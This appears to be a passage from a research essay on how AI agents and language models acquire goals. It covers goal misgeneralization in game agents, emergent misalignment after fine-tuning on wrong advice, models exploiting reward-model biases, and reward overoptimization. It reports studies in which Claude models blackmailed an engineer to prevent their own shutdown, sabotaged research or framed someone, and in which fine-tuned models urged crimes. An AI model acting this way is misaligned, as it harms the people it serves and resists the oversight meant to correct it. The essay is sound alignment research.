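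*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with ten training runs, and the agents scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or invisible. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

If the coin is always at the end of a level, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so training can't correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal, as in Hubinger's gold coin example. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and those agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

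The network may have behaved this way because it never learned to represent the coin, since the wall marked the same spot, or because it learned a representation that its choices did not depend on. The success of varied training fits both explanations, because a few unusual levels could teach a network to recognise coins or could connect its choices to a representation it already had.

Langosco and colleagues separately studied their network's two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that forecasts future reward. They showed the critic images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its forecast was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They then made the end wall passable. The actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's forecast was highest just before the wall.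 Apparently, the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to forecast high reward at the wall. Neither depended much on the coin, but the network could still have represented the coin somewhere.

### A maze network that tracks the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

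The network reached the cheese in about 71% of roughly 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some point. Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese also mattered, even among mazes where the walk was equally long. Only the length of the walk would matter for an agent that planned its route to the cheese, so closeness in the image seems to have made the network more likely to go to the cheese.

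Halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids, called channels, each a rough map of the maze. In 11 of them, activity was high at the cheese's location. To find out whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their contents with activity recorded from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. A new cheese location may call for the same turn at the fork, so the 40% does not measure how often the replacement worked. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some information besides the cheese's location.

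The researchers could even redirect the network by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers that make up its activity at that stage. It then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured how well this worked by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to each move on the shortest path to the chosen square. In mazes 13 squares wide, the mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The network was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

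This network often went to the corner even though it could locate the cheese, so a missing concept doesn't explain its failure. A missing concept may explain the failure in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the wall during training. The cheese had moved around within its region, which gave the network a reason to locate it. Networks trained with the cheese in a single square or a two-by-two region never pursued it outside the top-right region.

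The experiment comes close to the intervention test for a pointer objective. The researchers kept the image the same and changed an internal estimate of where the cheese was, and the network's choices often followed. But altering the middle layers of a fixed detector, such as a smile detector, could also change its score, and that would not make it a pointer. The altered variable has to belong to a world model that the agent can correct with other evidence. The maze network has no memory, so it computes the cheese's position afresh from each image and could not retain that position if something hid the cheese. Its pursuit of cheese therefore depends on an internal representation of something visible, which is closer to a detector than to an estimate of something hidden.

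### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with a memory. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. One bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent's designers gave it no explicit world model or search procedure, but its network runs three rounds of computation before each move.

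The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things from the network's activity at each square: from which direction, if any, the agent would later step onto the square, and in which direction, if any, it would later push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that read only the board. The predictions formed paths linking boxes to targets when drawn on the board.

The paths also developed like plans, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, its forecasts became more accurate.

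To test whether these forecasts affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short solution and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They edited the network's activity so that it represented "never" on squares along the short route and represented the first step of the long route as planned. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using untrained probes.

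| What the researchers edited | How often behaviour changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Maze: position of the cheese | Different move at the fork in 40% of cases | 11% when the copied position was the same |
| Sokoban: where the agent will walk | Long route in 90–99% of levels, depending on the layer | 28–34% with untrained probes |
| Sokoban: where the agent will push a box | Long route in 56–81% of levels, depending on the layer | 4–32% with untrained probes |

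Results varied widely among untrained probes. The evidence is strongest in the network's last layer, where edits to the planned pushes worked in 81% of levels and the comparison edits worked in 4%. In the first layer, the figures were 56% and 32%.

The experiment is good evidence that the agent acts on internal plans, but it does not show that the agent's objective is a pointer into a world model. The researchers changed the agent's forecast of its own moves, not a variable that its objective might depend on. The agent still put every box on a target, and only its route changed. A test of the objective would leave the board unchanged and alter the network's estimate of where the targets are, or of whether a box is already on one. If the agent then planned a route to the false target, that would show that its choice of plans depends on the estimate.

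Even that result would leave open whether an agent's objective can depend on something it can't observe, such as an illness in a patient who looks well. The Sokoban agent can see the whole board, so an objective that depended on the boxes' predicted positions would still concern something that will be visible when it happens.

### Predicting goals from training history

These studies each examined what one kind of training produced. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents to find out how goals depend on the whole course of training. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most then trained on a different goal object. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

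Brown and Young then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs, including objects with a colour and shapes that had never been goals, and ran each pair 100 times per agent. Training didn't require the agents to have consistent preferences among these objects, but their preferences were largely consistent. The researchers scored each object using three-quarters of an agent's choices, and from these scores they could predict which object the agent would prefer in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

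Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the most influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond mainly preferred red things. In a different maze, Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more than shape. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent learns to pursue therefore depends on the particular colours, shapes and network.

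Agents also kept pursuing early goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue things and diamonds. But when the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned to value the new feature only a little. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

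Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. It gives each object a value

v = φ · S w

where φ lists the object's features, w holds weights that change during training, and S is a table of numbers that makes some features easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect another. The probability that the agent reaches object a when object b is also present is

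P(a) = exp(vₐ) / ( exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b) + 1 )

The 1 stands for reaching neither. The method simulates training by raising the weights of the goal's features until the goal's value approaches a fixed level, about 1.4 in the fitted model.

A simplified version, in which all features are equally easy to learn and all weights start at 0, reproduces both effects. Training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond weights of 0.7 each. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross 0.7 each and doesn't change the blue and diamond weights, so the agent still values blue diamonds at 1.4. If the first goal is a red diamond instead, red already has a weight of 0.7 when the second stage begins, so the red cross starts with a value of 0.7. Training then adds the 0.7 needed to reach 1.4, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.05 and cross at 0.35, half of what cross would have gained without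 the first stage.

The full method has 57 parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it to all their data, it correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.71% of pairs with a clear preference. A version based only on the last stage of training scored 77.28%. A version based on both stages, but without their order, scored 87.10%, so the order explains little of the overall variation, though it matters when two goals share a feature. The full method scored lower, 79.03%, on a measure that excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

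When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the method also predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages, with about half the error of a baseline that treats every outcome as equally likely. However, each agent came from a single training run, and all of them used the same learning algorithm and type of network.

These preferences look much like the weighted sum in a hard-wired objective. To test how well sums of features could account for each agent's choices, Brown and Young fitted such sums directly to the choices, and also fitted a separate value for every object. On their measure of error, the sums improved on random guessing by 88% as much as the separate values did. Similarly, the effects of stripes and red colouring on the gull chick's response were nearly additive. But the mazes contained only visible objects, so the agents had no hidden variable to pursue. A study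 of behaviour also can't show how an agent's network represents what the agent pursues.

In mazes without a distractor, an agent learning to reach a red cross never met a blue diamond, so it lost no reward by continuing to value one. This is a simple explanation for why the earlier goal persisted, and more capable agents could keep an early goal for the same reason.

### Having a world model and using it

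All these agents learned one goal at a time, whereas the theorem by Richens and colleagues guarantees an accurate world model in capable agents that receive many different multi-step goals as instructions.

The theorem depends on the range of goals an agent can pursue. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next moment while its choices give no information about how likely one state is to follow another. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a CoinRun agent, which has one goal and receives no instructions, has a world model.

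One experiment tested a method for extracting a model from an agent's choices, using a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents broke the theorem's assumptions because they failed completely at some goals. Even so, the extracted models were accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that has a model need not use it. The theorem would apply even to an agent whose policy was a table listing the right action for every goal and situation. The table would contain the information about the world, but no objective would take that information as input.

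The theorem also can't be used to distinguish a pointer objective from a hard-wired one. The goals in its proof are states the agent can fully observe, so "reach this state" and "receive this observation" are the same goal.

### Improving the model without changing the goal

The most direct test of tracking would improve an agent's world model without changing its goal training. In CoinRun, researchers could train two copies of an agent on the same rewarded levels, with the coin always at the end. One copy would also learn to predict what happens in levels where the coin is elsewhere, without receiving any reward there. If that copy then collected more coins, better knowledge alone would have improved its goal. It might instead only reach the right-hand wall faster, which would mean it was using the better knowledge to pursue the same goal as before. None of the studies above included this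 experiment.

Armstrong and colleagues came closest, with a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. Their agent trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

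A person could choose between the two candidate reward functions by looking at one typical image for each. When the coin reward was chosen, the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps and then got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, without a human choice, got the coin in 65.42%.

The unrewarded levels clearly helped, but the experiment didn't hold the goal fixed. The agent acquired a new reward function and practised with it in the new kind of level, so better knowledge of the world can't explain all of the improvement. Exploring let the algorithm separate two goals that had looked identical in training, but a person still had to pick the one the designers had meant.

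## Evidence from language models

Pretraining gives a language model concepts such as illness, crime and kindness before developers fine-tune it to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning can then attach the model's behaviour to these concepts, whereas the CoinRun agent had to learn both what a coin was and what to do about it from the same rewards.

Fine-tuning can test whether training ties a language model's behaviour to concepts it already has. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to give bad advice about car repairs. If the model learns only a rule about car repairs, its answers about politics and money should stay the same. If training ties its behaviour to a broader concept, such as a speaker who wishes people harm, those answers should change too, even though no training example mentioned politics or money.

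### From bad advice to bad intentions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an insecure answer. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect and looked for its cause.

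Researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and produced a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on one set of answers, then asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

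Models became broadly misaligned after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

A written answer can carry many traces of its author's character, so the models might have picked up malice from the examples themselves. To check this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another OpenAI model, o3-mini, with a grader that gave higher scores to inaccurate answers. A score contains far less information than a written answer, but training still caused substantial misalignment in many of the subjects. The researchers concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the network already represents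 it. A short pointer into a world model would be easy to specify for the same reason.

A simple calculation shows why a network might settle on the broader concept. Treat the model as a mixture of characters that it learned from human writing, and suppose that training reweights each character c by how well it predicts the examples:

P(c | examples) ∝ P(c) · P(examples | c)

Suppose a malicious character starts with a weight of 0.01, and a kind character who happens to give bad advice about cars starts with a weight of 0.001. If both would give the same bad advice, the malicious character remains ten times as likely as the kind one, however many examples the model sees. Gradient descent doesn't follow this rule exactly, but Wang and colleagues offer much the same explanation. Fine-tuning strengthens characters who would give the bad advice, along with their wider range of behaviour.

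### Characters inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for these characters with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs learned 2.1 million components from pretraining text. The team picked out the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, added each one to the activity of the ordinary GPT-4o, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

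The strongest of the ten components responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Raising it made the ordinary model misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other components concern sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic advice. The reasoning o3-mini wrote before answering also sometimes mentioned morally dubious characters, including a "bad boy persona".

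In Wang and colleagues' study, the toxic persona's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. When they mixed wrong answers with correct ones, its activity increased with as little as 5% wrong answers, but misaligned behaviour appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

These interventions resemble the test for a pointer objective, since the researchers changed an internal variable and the model's behaviour changed as a result. But the toxic persona describes the speaker, not an outcome the speaker wants. It affects which character is answering, and so perhaps which objective applies. The experiments are strong evidence that training can attach behaviour to a concept from pretraining, but weaker evidence that a model's goals take their input from its estimates of the world.

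Each set of wrong answers also activated its own mixture of components rather than a single one, and no fine-tuned model behaved quite like a model with just one component raised. Raising the toxic persona component led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while raising a satire component did produce factual errors.

Some of what the models learned stayed narrow. Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on secure code for 35 small steps, which cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice cut them to 0.5%, although health has no obvious connection with code. But after further training on each, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice had suppressed the malicious character without fully removing the habit of writing insecure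 code.

### What connects the cases

Traits other than malice also spread like this. In late 2025, researchers reported "weird generalization," in which training on a narrow cue brings out a whole character or historical period that the model knows from pretraining. The cue might be only a very small part of how that character talks.

A 2025 study of hidden objectives by Samuel Marks and colleagues is closer to a test of goals. Their model had learned from documents about the biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. They trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that the documents described but that it had never been trained to exploit. Two quirks of style may have nothing in common except that reward models favour them, so the model's behaviour seems to have depended on its beliefs about what reward models favour, as the behaviour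 of the late version of o3 did in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues. In both studies, the model's behaviour closely followed a concept that a developer would not want it to pursue.

Some of these results could instead arise because two questions produce similar activity inside a network, so that training on one changes the answer to the other, whether or not the network has a concept that covers both. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) provides some support for this. Emergent misalignment varied a good deal from question to question, and a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted activity in similar directions for the training examples and the test questions. However, a shared concept of a malicious speaker would also produce similar shifts.

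Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution, a model that fitted the training examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples. In the calculation above, this solution corresponds to the kind character who gives bad car advice, and it was hard to reach through training.

An experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) better separates similarity of content from similarity of character. Developers often put instructions before a user's question, and each set of instructions can bring out a somewhat different persona. The researchers represented each persona as a direction in the network's activity. The effects of fine-tuning under one set of instructions spread further when its persona was closer to the model's default one. After the researchers moved a persona closer to the default by training on unrelated web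 text, the effects of later fine-tuning spread more widely. They had deliberately changed only the distance between the personas, so the resemblance between training examples and test questions is an unlikely explanation.

How far a persona spreads also depends on the part of the network that training changes. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a model's answers fit a persona in the subject it was trained on, r₁, and in other subjects, r₂. The two rates often follow a straight line once a standard transformation has stretched out the percentages near 0 and 100:

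Φ⁻¹(r₂) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(r₁)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a were −1 and b were 1, a model that showed the persona in 50% of answers on its training subject would show it in about 16% elsewhere, and one that reached 84% would show it in about 50% elsewhere. When the researchers trained only three neighbouring layers, the line for unsafe personas was steeper if those layers were early in the network. The same examples can therefore teach a model something broader or narrower depending on which layers are trained, which a theory based only on the available concepts would not predict.

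### Teaching reasons

Developers would like intended values to spread as easily. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure in Anthropic's Claude models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes did serious harm to achieve their goals, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown.

The team thinks the main cause was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and had not covered tasks in which a model uses tools and acts on its own. In those unfamiliar tasks, the model relied on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, probably from science fiction. In one test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

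Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of additional training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenes like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenes, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
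| The same, with about three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The scenes without ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens (word fragments) of text, had little effect, even though every scene showed an AI declining an opportunity much like those in the tests. In the advice, the user faced the dilemma, not the AI. Only 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenes with reasoning, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenes like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved in very different situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

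The team also trained models on texts about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Together, these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that documents give the model a detailed picture of Claude's character, so that training on a few of its traits brings out the rest, as in the study of hidden objectives. This would work like a pointer design, with the documents supplying the concept and the examples of behaviour binding to it. After this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, a sign that the binding was incomplete. The difference remained even in Claude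 Opus 4.5, so a model can know what its developers intend without fully adopting it.

### Which concept the training reached

Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about alignment training. Lindsey writes that it often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because most of the weak results in *Teaching Claude Why* are also cases where training changed behaviour only in narrow contexts. Neither the successes nor the failures are in dispute, but the difference in how well the training generalised still needs to be explained.

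Binding is one possible explanation. A scene in which an AI declines to blackmail an engineer fits many variables, such as "blackmail", "a suspiciously convenient opportunity" and "harm to someone who trusts me". Readers can't tell which one matters from the good behaviour alone, but they can if the scene includes the AI's reason for declining. The same reason applies when a user wants to break a rule at work.

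But the advice differed from the plain scenes in other ways. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each response to fit the constitution as closely as possible, which could have improved the answers' decisions, tone and thoroughness as well as their reasons. A cleaner experiment would keep every decision the same and replace the reasons with irrelevant ones of equal length.

Surface similarity can't easily explain the results, since the advice looked less like the tests than the scenes did. A subtler similarity might, because the model reasons in writing before it acts in the dilemmas. The advice training may have given it a habit of writing ethical analysis, and that analysis may then have led it to a better choice. In one example after the training, it listed five options and weighed the ethics of each before accepting the shutdown. Such a habit would help whenever the model had space to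 write, but it would not be an objective that reads any particular variable.

Variety is another explanation. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests the same but varied the instructions and added descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task. Misbehaviour in the dilemmas then fell somewhat faster during training. The changes taught no new reasons, so variety itself must help, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

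It is also unclear why malice should spread more easily than good values. Part of the difference may come from how it is measured. A model that already gives good answers can't show much improvement after training on correct advice, while a malicious character shows up almost anywhere. The misaligned models also recovered quickly, which suggests that good behaviour can spread, at least when training returns a model to a character it has recently had. An AI that follows Anthropic's constitution in strange situations is a more specific character than a villain, and pretraining data contains far fewer examples of it.

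Researchers could test these explanations by finding the internal variable for a principle, changing it and seeing whether the model's choices change in situations that share only that principle. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what a model writes may reveal less about which concept its choice depended on, and such tests may become more necessary.

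### How much optimisation a reward model withstands

Fine-tuning often uses a learned reward model in place of human judges. People compare pairs of answers, a network learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the assistant to earn high scores from that network. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it can use concepts that model has already learned, such as honesty and helpfulness. But if developers freeze the reward model before training the assistant, its versions of those concepts stay fixed, as in Hibbard's frozen recogniser of happiness. The question is whether a frozen reward model built from a more knowledgeable language model remains a good guide for longer when an assistant tries to maximise its score.

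Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this without human judges. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the target. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts and then optimised against them. One way to do this is to generate n answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. As n rose, the target's rating of the chosen answers went up and later came down, following the formula

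R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The coefficient α sets how quickly the true rating rises at first, and β how quickly the errors accumulate. The rating peaks at α²/4β, when d is α/2β. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, the peak is 1, at a distance of 2. Halving β doubles both numbers. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from tests with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

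Larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, which follows a slightly different formula, the same α fitted every model size, so the benefit of size came from a smaller β. A smaller β meant that more optimisation was possible before the reward model's errors outweighed the benefits.

If a reward model's score were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores would always raise the true value on average, though by less than the scores rise. The true rating fell, so the reward models' errors must have had some other pattern. For example, the models may have given high scores to features that go with good answers only in the range seen in training.

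Another result from Gao and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that a network with broad knowledge needs only a few labels to bind to the right concept. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models did not pass this threshold much sooner, though they improved faster afterwards. Gao and colleagues caution that the threshold may be an artifact of their setup and that other internal findings contradicted it.

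They also compared assistants with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but its true rating peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its score and its true rating was about the same. Being more capable therefore did not make the larger assistant exploit the errors sooner, though they tested only two sizes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train an assistant directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The true quality of the assistant's answers still rose and then fell. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length, the sort of proxy that a hard-wired objective uses. But correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't have been the only flaw.

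Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much the number of comparisons limits the gain. In their theory, the best possible improvement in true reward is roughly

σ √( 2 · min(K, log(pM)) )

where σ is how much the quality of answers varies, K is the square of the distance d, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A developer with few comparisons gains nothing by optimising harder, and one who barely optimises gains nothing from more comparisons.

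The formula was tested with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the target. Models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. At every size, the peak true reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

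The theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, so learning that one answer is good reveals nothing about the quality of another. A shared concept such as honesty would make that inference possible. The close fit doesn't show that the reward models lacked useful concepts, because the researchers fitted the height and steepness of each curve to the data, and better concepts could change either. But even the largest of these models evidently still needed far more comparisons for each further improvement, despite their knowledge from pretraining.

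### Rewards from inside a network

A language model's internal activity may contain better judgements than its answers do, and developers can use those judgements as rewards. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method to reduce hallucinations (false claims stated as fact) in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

A stronger model with web search first checked Gemma's claims. Probes trained on Gemma's internal activity found claims and predicted which ones were false. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep, withdraw or correct it, and two more probes estimated whether the withdrawal or correction had dealt with the error. The reward for reinforcement learning included these estimates and ratings for clarity and relevance.

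The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from Gemma itself hallucinating less after training, 13 from fixing errors the probes flagged, and 35 from leaving the corrections in the text, which made the rest of Gemma's answer more accurate. The trained model made as many claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it had not simply become vaguer.

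When Prasad and colleagues generated 256 possible responses to each flagged claim, using the probes to choose among them gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than using Gemma's own ratings out of ten. The network therefore contained information about which responses were good that was missing from its ratings. Using the probes was also about 90 times cheaper than having the stronger model check every response.

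This comes close to building a pointer objective by hand, since the reward depends on a network's own estimate of whether a claim is true. But labels still determined which variable was used. The stronger model produced the labels used to train the probes and, by much the same procedure, those used to measure their success, so any consistent mistake it made could have affected both training and evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this.

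During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma rather than the student, so the student could not raise its reward by changing the activity that the probes measured. This protects against the kind of self-deception in which the household robot overwrote its own model. But any fixed copy would also keep rewarding an old belief after the student had learned that the belief was false.

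Afterwards, Prasad and colleagues ran the same probes on the trained model's activity, and the probes worked just as well for choosing responses. A live reference thus survived this amount of training, although the training gave the student no incentive to interfere with it. The researchers accept that, with more optimisation, a student might learn to mislead even the frozen probes.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a live reading where an error would do less harm. A probe on the model's current activity predicts the reward it should expect, and training compares the actual reward with that prediction:

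advantage = actual reward − predicted reward

The actual reward still comes from an external check, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is right. A poor prediction makes learning noisier, but it can't cause the check to mark a wrong answer as right. By contrast, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on internal signals with no external reward. If such a signal were the model's confidence in its answers, the model could score well by becoming confident, whether or not it was right.
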